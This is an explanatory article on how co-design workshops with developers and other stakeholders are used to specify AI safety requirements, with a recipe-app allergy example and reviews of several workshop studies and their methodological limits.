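# Specifying AI safety requirements with developers: co-design workshops, thematic analysis and what they can establish

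## What does it mean to specify a safety requirement together with developers?

A safety requirement states what a system must do, or must never do, so that a dangerous state or behaviour does not end in harm. Engineers have long written such requirements for aircraft and power plants. For software that contains artificial intelligence (AI), some researchers and companies now write them in workshops, where the people who build a system meet safety specialists, designers, lawyers, domain experts or users. The organisers record the discussion, sort it into themes (patterns of meaning across the transcripts) and turn the themes into requirements. The practice takes its vocabulary from safety engineering and its way of working from design research. The two fields do not always mean the same thing by "requirement", which affects how one reads the studies.

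### A recipe app and a peanut allergy

Suppose a recipe app has a chat assistant. A user enters a peanut allergy in her profile and asks for a quick dinner. The hazard is that the assistant recommends a dish with peanuts. The harm is an allergic reaction. The hazard does not always cause one, since she may read the ingredients and cook something else.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a hazard analysis method, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. It separates hazards from losses because designers control only part of the world. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the position of the nearest city, but they can control the release of radioactive material. Similarly, the recipe company controls what the assistant recommends but not what anybody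 eats. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard more broadly, as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, which would include the user's carelessness at the stove. The narrower definition works better for writing requirements, because a requirement has to bind someone who can act on it.

Leveson and Thomas turn a hazard into a requirement by inverting the condition. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". In the recipe app, the requirement would be that the assistant must never present a dish as suitable for a user if it contains an allergen in that user's profile. Another requirement can cover cases where the hazard has already occurred. For example, the app must detect the mistake and warn the user before she cooks. Neither requirement specifies a mechanism. Leveson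 and Thomas advise against specifying one so early because it can lead a team to overlook better solutions.

The mechanism is the safeguard, which here might be a filter that compares every ingredient list with the profile before the answer appears on the screen. An acceptance criterion is the observable result that decides whether the app meets the requirement, such as no listed allergen in 5,000 test answers to users with allergies. The safety outcome is what happens to people once the app is in use, including whether they have allergic reactions and how many. *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safeguard as a protective measure "intended" to prevent harm, so calling the filter a safeguard describes its purpose without establishing that it works.

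The meaning of "safety" is disputed. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the industrial standard IEC 61508, which defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or of damage to people's health, property or the environment. It then shows how writers on AI have widened the term to cover discrimination, misinformation and deliberate misuse. An allergic reaction is a safety matter under any of these definitions, but an assistant that offers worse recipes to people who write in broken English is one only under the wider definition. Workshop organisers therefore need to decide which definition they are using before they ask for requirements.

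### Two kinds of developer

The recipe company probably did not train the language model behind its assistant. A model is the program that turns an input into an output; a system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window and content filters. A model developer trains the model, while a downstream developer builds a product on a model that someone else trained.

A model developer has access to the training data and the training process, and can change how the model behaves for everyone who builds on it, but it cannot see the recipe database, the allergy profiles or the screen layout. The downstream developer can see and change all of these, along with the model's instructions and the filters around it, and can train some models further. It usually lacks an account of how the model came to behave as it does. Gao and colleagues list poor documentation and a knowledge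 gap between model designers and downstream developers among the obstacles to preventing failures.

How much safety work the downstream developer must do depends on the model. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, most closed models offered over the internet come with some safety mechanisms, such as content filters, while developers who use open models are more affected by the immaturity of the available safety tools. In either case, a general content filter is unlikely to flag peanuts as a danger to a user who is allergic to them.

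So a requirement has to specify who should meet it. "The assistant must check each dish against the user's profile" is a task for the recipe company, and the model developer could do nothing with it. If the requirement is "The model must not drop ingredients when it shortens a recipe", the recipe company can test for dropped ingredients and work around them, but only the model developer can address the problem in the original training. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, conclude that participation can have the most effect on systems built on top of large general-purpose models, because training those models is too expensive and too large in scale for any community-based process.

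### Participatory design and co-design

Participatory design, in which the people affected by a system share in decisions about it, grew out of workplace politics. In the late 1970s, as Elmqvist and colleagues recount, researchers and Scandinavian trade unions started joint projects because they were concerned that computers would replace workers or make their jobs less skilled. The projects required designers to learn how people did their work and workers to learn what the technology could do. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes one strand, the Collective Resource Approach, in which this shared knowledge also helped unions negotiate with employers. In the same period, large American corporations took up participatory design to improve office technology and save time and money. They involved users in the design whether or not those users benefited.

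*Co-creation and the new landscapes of design* (Sanders and Stappers, 2008) gives the usual definition of co-design: "the creativity of designers and people not trained in design working together" as a design develops. This definition specifies who contributes but not who makes the final decisions. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025), a study of how experts draft rules for language models, distinguishes co-design from participatory design on this point. In its account, co-design includes a broader set of methods, often aims at a particular product and draws on participants' expertise, while participatory design keeps a commitment to democratic legitimacy and the redistribution of power.

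Sanders and Stappers might not accept such a clean division. They treat co-design as a newer name for a practice that grew out of participatory design, and they write that it threatens company hierarchies because it requires managers to give up control to customers or users. But a company can run a co-design session, keep the ideas and still make the decision itself, so readers cannot tell from the label alone who decides.

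Developers fit awkwardly into either tradition. In co-design, the person whom the design will eventually serve takes part as the "expert of his/her experience". In the recipe app, that person is the user with the allergy, whereas the developer's experience is of building the assistant. Organisers who invite developers can easily use co-design techniques, but the democratic argument, that people who must live with a machine should have a say in it, does not apply to developers merely because they take part.

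### Informant, co-author, tool user

A developer can take part in such research as an informant, explaining how a system works or how a team builds it. Gao and colleagues, for example, interviewed 16 practitioners for about an hour each, surveyed 86, and compared the developers' concerns with 874 failures from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. Their findings describe how downstream developers think and work, and someone could then use them to write requirements for a particular product.

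A developer who co-authors a safety requirement helps to word it, argues about its conditions and exceptions, and may vote on the final text. At a recipe company, for example, she might object that "contains an allergen" is too weak because a third of the recipes in the database have no complete ingredient list. She might then propose that the assistant treat any recipe without a complete list as unsafe.

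Developers can also be the intended users of a tool that the research produces. Feng and colleagues mention Farsight and Blip, which help developers anticipate the effects of their work by finding or generating scenarios. To design such a tool, researchers ask developers what would help them. The answers are requirements for the tool, such as fitting into the existing workflow or showing real incidents. They are not safety requirements for the system the developer will build.

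Studies that specify safety requirements for a model are easily confused with studies that specify requirements for a tool. Both recruit developers, hold workshops, code the transcripts and produce a list of requirements, and both may have "safety" in the title. A single project can also do both. In the workshops that Feng and colleagues observed, nine mental health experts met with OpenAI and outside researchers over 15 weeks to sort example queries and to draft and vote on rules for how a language model should respond. In the last three of the 19 workshops, the researchers also showed the experts prototypes of a drafting tool and collected their feedback, so the same people helped write rules for a model and design software for writing rules. When the researchers later tested the finished tool with 22 experts, they found livelier collaboration and more novel rules than with a baseline.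 These results are evidence about the tool and the drafts, but they don't show whether a chatbot that follows those drafts is safer.

A quick check is to look at the requirement's grammatical subject. The requirement may be about safety if its subject is the recipe assistant, but if the subject is a dashboard, checklist or editor for the assistant's developers, any effect on safety depends on how they use it.

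### Six links from a remark to an outcome

Several steps lie between a remark in a workshop and any change in the harm users suffer. Each step needs evidence that the previous one does not provide.

| Link | In the recipe app | Evidence needed to reach the next link |
|---|---|---|
| Concern voiced | A developer says that the assistant sometimes leaves out ingredients when it shortens a recipe | Other passages in the transcripts that bear on the same point, including any that contradict it |
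| Theme | Short answers lose safety information | An account of how this leads to a hazard, in which product and for whom, and a decision to act on it |
| Requirement | The assistant must never present a dish as suitable if it contains an allergen in the user's profile | Reasons to think that a given measure covers the known routes to the hazard, and proof that it runs in the product |
| Safeguard | A filter compares the full ingredient list with the profile | A trial against a criterion fixed in advance, on requests like those of real users |
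| Test result | No listed allergen in 5,000 test answers | Records from actual use, and a comparison with what happens without the filter |
| Safety outcome | Fewer allergic reactions among users | |

A theme is a pattern, so thematic analysis may leave out a serious hazard that one engineer mentions only once. Turning a theme into a requirement then takes causal reasoning that the transcripts may not contain. For example, participants can worry at length about an assistant's short answers without anyone working out that it drops the last line of a recipe, which lists a peanut garnish.

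A system can meet its safety requirement and still be unsafe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates specification and validation, which concern the purpose of a system, from verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified. The test result in the table is verification. A system can pass the test even if the requirement is wrong or incomplete, and Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft accident that happened this way. Software on the aircraft kept pilots from switching on the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after touchdown, unless the plane was on the ground. It determined this partly from the weight on the wheels and how fast they turned. On a very wet runway, the wheels slid on the water, so the software did not receive the expected signals and the pilots could not use the reversers. The plane ran off the end of the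 runway, although no part of it had failed.

With AI systems, passing a test tends to be weaker evidence that the outcome will be safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. A chat assistant that accepts any sentence operates in such a domain. For example, a user may ask for a birthday menu for a friend's child whose peanut allergy is in no profile, and the filter will work as designed but still let peanuts through. A test score is therefore a proxy for the outcome. Only observation after release can show how good a proxy it is, so even a well-run workshop cannot supply that evidence.

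### What developers bring, and what they may not see

The first practical reason to involve developers is that they know details of a system that nobody else does. The Mars Polar Lander, another of Leveson and Thomas's examples, was lost because of a detail of this kind. The sensors on the spacecraft's legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. If someone who knew about the early start had discussed the requirements with someone who knew about the sensors, they might have caught the omission.

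Developers can also tell the other participants what a requirement would cost and whether anyone can build it. Cost matters even to willing teams. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* reports that a lack of standardisation lengthens development and makes safety measures more expensive to deploy. The same proceedings describe system developers as often the final link between safety policies and real operations, so a requirement they ignore will have little effect.

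It is harder to say whether developers are less likely to ignore a requirement they helped write. Elmqvist and colleagues report that Scandinavian workers resisted new technology less when they had influence over its introduction, but applying this to developers and safety requirements is an analogy. The findings of Gao and colleagues give more direct, though partial, support. The developers they studied were generally well aware of possible failures but often did too little about them in the early stages, particularly when preparing a project and choosing a model. Their main difficulty was a lack of concrete guidance. If that is right, a requirement precise enough to build to would help developers more than further warnings about risk, and they are well placed to judge when it is precise enough.

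The first reason for doubt is that developers know their system better than they know its effects. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers report with harms recorded in the news. System safety, failures and limitations made up 37% of the developers' risks but 24% of the recorded harms, a difference that the study links to developers' hands-on work building and testing models. News coverage also misses some harms, and the risks that developers raised still accounted for over half of those recorded. But a workshop may do little to correct the imbalance if all the participants are software developers. The workshop format is not enough by itself either. Sanders and Stappers remarked in 2008 that participatory design at the time focused more on finding promising opportunities than on identifying and reducing adverse consequences.

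## How is a co-design workshop run?

Whether a workshop identifies dangers depends a good deal on choices the organisers make beforehand, such as which product to pick and what to tell participants about it. Four recent studies describe these choices in enough detail to follow a workshop from start to finish. The organisers asked participants for the dangers of a particular product in only one of the four. The other three studies mainly produced requirements for screens and documents, but they used the same steps as a workshop on safety requirements would, and each step can bias the result in similar ways.

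### Choosing the system and the scope

Organisers first decide which system the participants will discuss, and for which use. Without such a limit, a two-hour session can easily produce only general worries about AI. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) set a very narrow limit in *RiskRAG*, which aimed to improve the risk sections of model cards, the short documents that developers publish alongside a model. They met 16 AI developers one at a time for 40 minutes each, and asked each to decide whether bert-base-uncased, a widely downloaded language model, would suit a chatbot that answers questions about job applicants' CVs and helps filter them.

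Because everyone faced the same decision, the researchers could compare the answers. But a hiring chatbot probably brings discrimination to mind more readily than physical injury, and the developers had little reason to raise the concerns that a medical use would prompt. The scenario may also have shaped their request for a report that ties risks to specific real-world uses, since they had just tried to judge a specific use using a general document.

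A facilitator at the recipe company would face the same problem. If her scenario features a user who has entered their own allergy, the participants will discuss the filter and may never bring up the birthday menu for a friend's child.

Using more than one scenario in a workshop can show whether a finding depends on the product being discussed. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested whether an AI assistant helps teams list the effects of a product. They used a companion chatbot, which they class as limited risk under the European Union's AI Act, and a high-risk system for monitoring and allocating donor kidneys. The assistant clearly seemed to help with the chatbot but helped much less with the kidney system, so a study of the chatbot alone would have been misleading.

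Participants can also bring their own cases. Before turning to the hiring chatbot, Rao and colleagues spent 15 minutes of each session on a model card the developer had brought. The card was for a model the developer had used in the past six months.

### The briefing

A briefing gives participants a shared task and enough background to start on it, but it can also give them the answers the workshop is meant to draw from them. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops, each with three people who had experience of marking student tests. Each workshop took two sessions of two hours. The participants checked marks an AI system had awarded and then designed a screen to help them do this. Before the participants began, the researchers told them that such work can be "very tiring, frustrating, and hard", and that, according to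 the evidence, people who oversee AI systems do not make them more accurate.

The participants later described themselves as frustrated, tired or useless. They may well have felt that way without the warning, since they had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. But the design does not separate the effect of the task from that of the warning, and Faas and colleagues do not discuss the wording of the briefing among their limitations.

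The instructions also asked participants to think about how enjoyable each way of checking would be, and the second session opened with the goal of making the job "easier and more fun". One group then designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny student answers, and another added a penguin that dances when a student does well. It is hard to tell how much these features reflect what overseers want rather than what the researchers asked for.

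To make the results more precise, Govers and colleagues used their briefing to ask participants for risks that a team of developers could realistically address, described in enough detail for another developer to act on. For the companion chatbot, "mental health" was too vague, but "sycophantic relationships with the companion" was specific enough. They also showed participants the criteria that outside raters would later use to mark the entries.

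This probably improved the lists, but a participant who follows the instruction will leave out dangers that developers cannot fix, such as a company's decision to market a companion to lonely teenagers. Likelihood was also one of the marking criteria, so a rare danger could look like a weak entry, although severity counted as well.

### Playing a developer

Govers and colleagues held 15 workshops with 82 participants in total. They told participants to take the perspective of developers at the company behind "Salieri", an invented chatbot that offers companionship and emotional support. Each group mixed people from private companies, researchers and students, and included at least two people with a background in computer science. Some participants therefore knew how such systems generally work, although none had built Salieri.

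Somebody who works on a real companion chatbot would know things that no description contains. She might know that the team switched off a filter last month because users complained, or that the chatbot loses track of a conversation after a certain length. A role-player cannot supply these details, and they can matter as much as the early software start did on the Mars Polar Lander.

A real developer may also have to build the safeguard she proposes, explain the delay to her manager and admit to a flaw in her own work. This can make her proposals more realistic, but it can also make her more guarded. Role-players have no such reason to hold back, which helps if the aim is a long list of possible dangers. Govers and colleagues recruited individuals instead of existing teams so that earlier relationships would not affect the discussion, and they recommend that later studies look at leadership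 and power within real teams. Their workshops therefore show how educated people reason about a product from a description, but are much weaker evidence of what a product team would disclose or agree to build.

### Trying the system, or recording it in use

People often describe their work differently from how they do it, so some organisers have participants use the system before discussing it. Faas and colleagues did this, telling participants that the AI system had already marked the tests and that they only needed to check its marking. In all four groups, most participants still began by marking every test themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They later agreed that this was inefficient, and one said that the layout of the answers had triggered old habits from marking exams. If interviewed without first using the system, the same person might have sincerely described a sensible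 plan for spot checks.

The participants had almost no experience with automated marking and spent only 20 minutes with the system. People who oversee such a system for a year would probably have other problems, including some caused by growing used to it.

Diaries cover a longer period than the workshop itself. For *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) recruited 12 people who used language models for research and took part as users, not developers. Two weeks before the workshops, they sent participants a form for recording moments when a model's response did not fit the situation. Each entry covered what the person had wanted, what the model produced, how the person responded and how it ended.

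The entries included invented authors, false quotations and code fixes that the chatbot had labelled "bulletproof" but that did not work. One participant had asked for publications on antislavery movements and received mostly American material. Another had asked for help with a plan for handling distress among research participants, and the model suggested that avoiding people in the middle of a mental health crisis would not fit her approach. This last entry describes a hazard in the strict sense, and the people it could harm are not users of the model. A facilitator inventing scenarios at a desk might not have thought of it.

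A diary contains only what its author noticed, so a researcher who believes a fabricated reference won't record the error. Rare failures may not occur among 12 people in two weeks, and a few participants reported that the model had served them well. Participants can't try a product that does not exist yet or keep a diary of using it, so they have to work from a written description, as they did with Salieri.

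### Writing alone, then sorting the notes

Most organisers have participants write down their thoughts in silence before discussing them. According to Govers and colleagues, people in open discussions lose ideas while they wait for others to finish, and keep quiet if they expect others to judge them. Writing first can reduce both problems.

Faas and colleagues gave each participant sticky notes and a list of questions to reflect on. The group then went through the notes one by one, put related ones together, named the clusters and looked for connections between them. Designers call the result an affinity diagram. It reduces many remarks to a few topics that a group can discuss in the time available, and participants do part of the interpretation before researchers code the material.

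The questions, the length of the notes and the sorting all affect which concerns a workshop records. The questions in this study covered the participants' goals, strategies and feelings, but not what would happen to a student if an error went undetected. That is reasonable for a study of working conditions, but a team looking for hazards would need different questions. The organisers also asked for as few words as possible on each note so that everyone could read it from their seat. When people write this briefly, they leave out conditions and exceptions first. At the recipe company, "drops ingredients" would fit on a note, while "drops the last ingredient if the user asks for a short version" might not. A note that resembles no other has no obvious place on the wall. The moderator can give it its own cluster or let the group add it to a larger one, where its point may be lost.

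In some methods, participants fill in a fixed structure instead of a blank wall. Govers and colleagues tried two of these. In a Futures Wheel, participants write a development in the middle, such as companion chatbots becoming common. They write its consequences in a ring around it, then the consequences of those in the next ring, up to three rings. In Empathy Mapping, they choose a person whom the product affects and write down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. Each team did this for two people, one they could relate to and one they could not.

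For the chatbot, both methods did clearly better than free brainstorming, and the researchers dropped it from the workshops on the kidney system. But the Futures Wheel can exclude a danger that only one person in the room understands, because participants add a consequence to the first ring only if everyone agrees that it is plausible.

### Ranking

A group cannot work out solutions for everything on the wall, so Arzberger and colleagues asked each group to choose one form of misalignment for the second half of the workshop. The group that included the person who wrote the distress entry chose to aim for a model that lets researchers work with vulnerable people carefully and responsibly. Problems that no group chose received no further attention, however serious they were.

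The developers who spoke to Rao and colleagues wanted a ranking too, because they expected readers to skip a long list of risks. The resulting tool ranks each risk by how many of the model's uses it applies to and whether it has led to a reported incident. This rule is practical and gives readers a reason for the order, but it places a danger without precedent towards the bottom, even if the consequences would be severe. Organisers of a safety workshop could reduce this problem by asking participants to vote separately on severity and likelihood, and by keeping the discarded notes.

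### Sketching solutions

Drawing a solution forces participants to be specific. Faas and colleagues began their second session with Crazy 8s, an exercise in which everyone writes down eight ideas in eight minutes without considering whether they are practical. Participants had half an hour to produce and select ideas, then 50 minutes to build a paper mock-up of their screen.

The mock-ups contained decisions that a list of wishes would probably not have included. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark because they thought it would draw people back into marking every test. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. But nobody has shown that these decisions are good. An overseer who does not have to judge each answer may save time, or may overlook more mistakes. Faas and colleagues did not build the screens or count how many errors people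 caught with them, and they call for further work on the effects of their recommendations.

The materials given to participants also matter. To avoid prompting participants, Arzberger and colleagues did not give them a list of values. For the design exercises, however, they supplied labelled pictures to serve as metaphors and a collection of buttons, sliders and displays. Several of the proposals included sliders. A more original proposal was a world map that shows which regions a response draws on, with a compass for shifting the focus to other regions.

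Participants found this last step difficult. Many could say what had gone wrong but struggled to connect it to a value, a goal and then a feature, and several designs remained abstract. Arzberger and colleagues attribute this partly to the participants not being designers. The difficulty is relevant to safety requirements, which also involve turning a complaint into something a team can build.

### Testing a prototype and returning with a revision

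A single workshop yields opinions about a problem, but organisers who return with a revised version can check whether they understood those opinions correctly. Rao and colleagues did this in five rounds. They drew two requirements for a risk report from eight earlier papers and drafted a first version. After each round of three or four sessions, they analysed the comments and changed the draft. The developers added five requirements, including examples of real uses, advice on reducing each risk and a clearer structure. The researchers later merged all seven into five.

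Each round involved new participants, so nobody felt obliged to defend an earlier suggestion. However, the developers who asked for a change never said whether the new draft gave them what they had meant. The researchers stopped when no significant new issues came up, which they describe as saturation. Every session used the same model and hiring chatbot, so the claim of saturation can apply only to that scenario.

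In the first evaluation, Rao and colleagues asked 50 developers to assess a model for a high-risk hiring application, and 74% preferred the new report to a standard model card. However, the new report had an advantage, because other developers had spent five rounds adapting it to a very similar task. In a more informative second evaluation, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals were asked to choose between two models for work in the media industry. With the new report, participants gave better reasons for their choice and decided more cautiously. These results come from an exercise, so they do not show what happens when a team under a deadline reads the same report.

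Govers and colleagues first developed their AI assistant in five workshops with 28 participants. An early version added ideas to the board on its own every five to seven minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The revised version responded only when the team asked for help. It could offer hints, refine or group existing notes, and look up real incidents.

The researchers then compared teams with and without the revised assistant in ten workshops with 54 new participants. For the companion chatbot, the assisted teams produced 242 entries and the unassisted teams 163, a difference of 48%. However, about half of the additional entries were benefits. The assisted teams listed 96 risks, compared with 80 for the unassisted teams. Outside raters scored the assisted teams higher on six of eight quality measures, such as plausibility and severity, but not on uniqueness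 or novelty.

The kidney system gave a weaker result. Assisted teams produced 138 entries, 41% more than the 98 from unassisted teams. (The study's text gives 22%, which matches only the figures for benefits.) Three quarters of the additional entries were mitigations, and the number of risks hardly changed, with 46 from assisted teams and 42 from unassisted teams. Raters judged the assisted teams' risks to be more specific to the product and their mitigations to be more effective, but saw no other improvement. The researchers suggest that an assistant helps most when the team knows enough to build on its suggestions. They also noticed that people tended to write about long-term effects on society, whereas the assistant mostly wrote about what the model could or could not do.

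Only one team worked with each of the ten combinations of product, brainstorming method and assistance, so a single talkative group could account for part of a difference in these figures. The raters judged how convincing each entry was. Comparing the entries with recorded incidents would have been a better test of whether the teams had found the dangers that matter.

The effect on participants is also ambiguous. Those who worked on the chatbot with the assistant reported less anxiety about the chatbot afterwards (1.77 against 2.47 on a five-point scale) and would have been more comfortable recommending it to a friend. This may be because they had found ways to reduce the risks. But a workshop can also reassure people too much, and one participant said that the team became less critical of the assistant's suggestions under time pressure.

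### An earlier case: the fairness checklist

Madaio, Stark and colleagues had used a similar process for AI products several years earlier, in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). They were responding to a wave of ethical principles that were too abstract to apply. Some organisations had turned their principles into checklists, but the researchers were concerned that people would misuse these unless they reflected what practitioners needed, so they developed a fairness checklist in several rounds with the people who would have to use it.

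According to Anne Boily's summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, 48 practitioners from a dozen companies took part. The researchers asked how they currently dealt with unfairness, what they wanted from a checklist and how it might work within their organisations. Boily adds that the researchers did not expect a procedure to resolve conflicts between values by itself. The resulting document, Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist*, includes advice on scope. It points out that a team which considers each group of people separately may miss harms to those who belong to more than one.

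*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) cites the checklist study, among others, for the point that practitioners may misuse or ignore a tool that does not suit their workflow and incentives. A checklist for every kind of product can also lack the detail that a particular team needs. For this reason, Madaio, Chen and colleagues later studied how practitioners adapt the fairness checklist to their own product and setting, in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*. They describe this adaptation as "articulation work", a term from sociology for the effort of making separate tasks and people fit together. The co-design process therefore continues after the organisers publish a document, because each team that uses it has to choose a system and a scope again, and someone needs the time to do it.

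### Group workshops, one-to-one sessions and interviews

A group workshop is most useful when each person knows only part of the problem, or when people disagree without knowing it. In one of the groups that checked test marks, a participant had concentrated on tests with full marks and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another had looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed and found the work more satisfying. Their discussion revealed two different ideas of what the overseer is for, which they might not have mentioned alone. However, confident speakers can dominate a group, and people may not criticise a colleague's work in front of others.

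In a one-to-one session, a developer can go through a document line by line and say what is missing, with no colleagues listening. A 40-minute session is also easier to schedule than an afternoon one, and the organisers can change the material between sessions. But only the researcher can question what the developer says, and the researcher usually knows less about the system.

Interviews do not need a prototype or a shared task. They are better suited to questions about the past, such as what a team did when a test failed or who decided to release the product anyway. Gao and colleagues held hour-long interviews of this kind with downstream developers. The weakness of interviews is that they depend on what people remember and how they see their own work. The overseers who ended up marking every test are an example.

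Researchers can combine interviews with workshops. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023) reports interviews with 23 practitioners from 17 companies about how different roles currently work together, followed by workshops to explore what could improve. Interviewing first is also useful in safety work, because the facilitator can use an incident that someone described in an interview instead of inventing a scenario.

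## Who should take part, and what does the mix change?

No workshop format can draw out knowledge that none of the participants have. At the recipe company, a team of engineers might describe the allergy filter accurately and never learn that a trace of peanut too small to appear in a recipe is dangerous for some people. The parent of an allergic child would probably mention this early on. Organisers therefore usually choose participants for what they know, which makes the workshops better but limits what anyone can conclude from them about developers in general.

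### Choosing people on purpose

In purposive sampling, researchers pick participants for their role, experience or knowledge instead of drawing them at random. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), for example, describes how researchers recruited members of industry teams who had already tried to involve users in finding fairness problems. They also invited practitioners who had not yet tried this, but all 12 participants had. Three had done so on their own initiative, to press for action on fairness inside their companies. Such a group can explain in detail how user audits work and where they go wrong, but it cannot show how many companies run them.

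If seven of 12 developers in a workshop worry about dropped ingredients, this does not show that most developers do. That conclusion would require a sample in which every developer had a known chance of selection, and more than 12 people. If half of a random sample of 12 raised a concern, the share among all developers could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. Even that range does not apply to a purposive sample, because selection may be related to people's opinions. Developers who give up an afternoon for a safety workshop probably worry about safety more than colleagues who declined.

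How participants were sampled matters less for finding hazards. If one engineer has seen the assistant drop an ingredient, that failure can happen, and the company should test for it even if no one else has noticed it. The sampling becomes a problem when someone claims that a requirement reflects what developers in general want, or that a hazard must be rare because no participant mentioned it.

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) the researchers behind *Co-Producing AI*, recruited participants for four three-hour workshops in Montréal on how to handle ethical problems in the design and use of AI. They used purposive sampling to get a range of disciplines and institutions. The 20 participants came from computer science, social science, law, philosophy and diversity work, and attended in groups of five to nine. Nine described themselves mainly as researchers, six as industry practitioners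 and five as civil-society advocates.

In his doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) explains that the labels for the three groups describe the sample and protect anonymity. The researchers did not use them to estimate what each sector thinks or to compare themes by role. With six industry participants, any such comparison would largely be between individuals, and "industry practitioner" can mean an engineer or a compliance officer.

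One theme was that the communities affected by a system should make the decisions. The organisers recruited by discipline and institution, so this theme mainly reflects what researchers, practitioners and advocates think those communities should have. One participant raised a practical obstacle to including them, saying that monthly meetings could continue "only if the budget covers childcare and travel".

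### What each participant can judge

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), a set of requirements for checking how reliably an AI system performs, recommends bringing in technical, domain, legal and organisational expertise before anyone makes the key decisions. Problems are harder to address if the right expert joins after testing has begun. The same applies to a workshop. The table shows what the recipe company could expect from six kinds of participant, based on their work and circumstances. These are tendencies, and one person may well fit two rows.

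| Participant | Typically adds | Cannot judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | How the assistant and filter work, where they fail and what a fix would cost | How badly a failure would hurt someone |
| Safety specialist | Methods for tracing a hazard to its causes, including unlikely combinations | Whether the description of the system is accurate and up to date |
| Designer | How a hurried cook reads the screen and which warnings she ignores | Whether the filter behind the screen works |
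| Lawyer | The company's legal duties and the records it must keep | Whether a lawful product is safe |
| Domain expert, such as an allergist | Which errors are dangerous and which only look alarming | How often the model makes them |
| Affected person | What happens in a real kitchen, including workarounds and misunderstandings | How common the experience is, or what in the software caused it |

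Organisers can easily confuse domain experts with decision subjects. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people want to know about automated decisions, defines domain experts as people who are competent in the field where the system operates and would probably use it. Decision subjects are people who are affected by a decision and might want to contest it, whether or not they use the system. An allergist can speak about allergies in general, but the child at the birthday party may have the most to lose, despite never having opened the app.

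People who are affected by an AI system but don't use it seldom take part. In a survey for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 58% of respondents had involved typical end users and 23% had involved domain experts. Only 11% had involved affected people who were not users, although 32% said their system affected such people. Teams mostly brought in outsiders to try a prototype or test usability, when much of the design was already in place.

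Local knowledge can also change what counts as a problem. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) reports co-design workshops with educators in Hawai'i on AI auditing tools. The community's circumstances affected which outputs the educators found concerning and which tools they needed. A general panel of users might not have noticed the same outputs.

### Do developers and the public want the same things?

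A survey from before chatbots became common suggests that people's priorities for AI depend partly on which group they belong to. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. After removing inattentive respondents, they had answers from 516 people from a sample matched to the US census, 140 AI practitioners, and 607 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online and may have labelled data for AI models.

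Among the public, 76% chose safety. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. Practitioners also gave lower ratings on average when respondents rated values for particular systems, such as a disease predictor or a film recommender. The crowdworkers' priorities were mostly close to the public's. A company that let only its developers rank concerns might therefore give safety less weight than its customers would.

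The size of the difference among developers in general remains uncertain. Of the 175 practitioners who originally took part, 156 had answered an open call on Twitter and 19 came from mailing lists at one large technology company. Part of the difference also came from the practitioners' politics rather than their work. Among practitioners, 52% described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the public, and this explained about 27% of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness.

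Individuals also varied widely within each group. The scenario and a person's group, demographics, politics and experience together explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in ratings, depending on the value being rated. Two practitioners would typically disagree with each other more than the average practitioner disagreed with the average member of the public. People who reported discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance. An organiser who invites one patient to speak for patients, or one woman to speak for women, is therefore relying on a weak link between group membership and opinion.

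We also can't tell from people's priorities who will notice a hazard. An engineer who ranks safety sixth may still be the only person who knows that the filter skips recipes without an ingredient list. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study with people who build AI agents, points out that the survey gave little insight into why respondents preferred one value to another. All three groups also agreed on one question that matters for safety requirements, putting safety ahead of autonomy and transparency when these conflicted.

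### What people without AI expertise noticed

In *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at what outsiders contribute to a search for harm. In co-design workshops, they asked 17 people with no AI expertise to audit two applications. One, SPARRA, helps Scotland's health service predict which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the coming year. The other is a prototype that analyses young children's speech to help psychologists and psychiatrists understand a child's bond with a caregiver. The participants, who included patient representatives, teachers and parents, were all possible users or people whom the decisions could affect.

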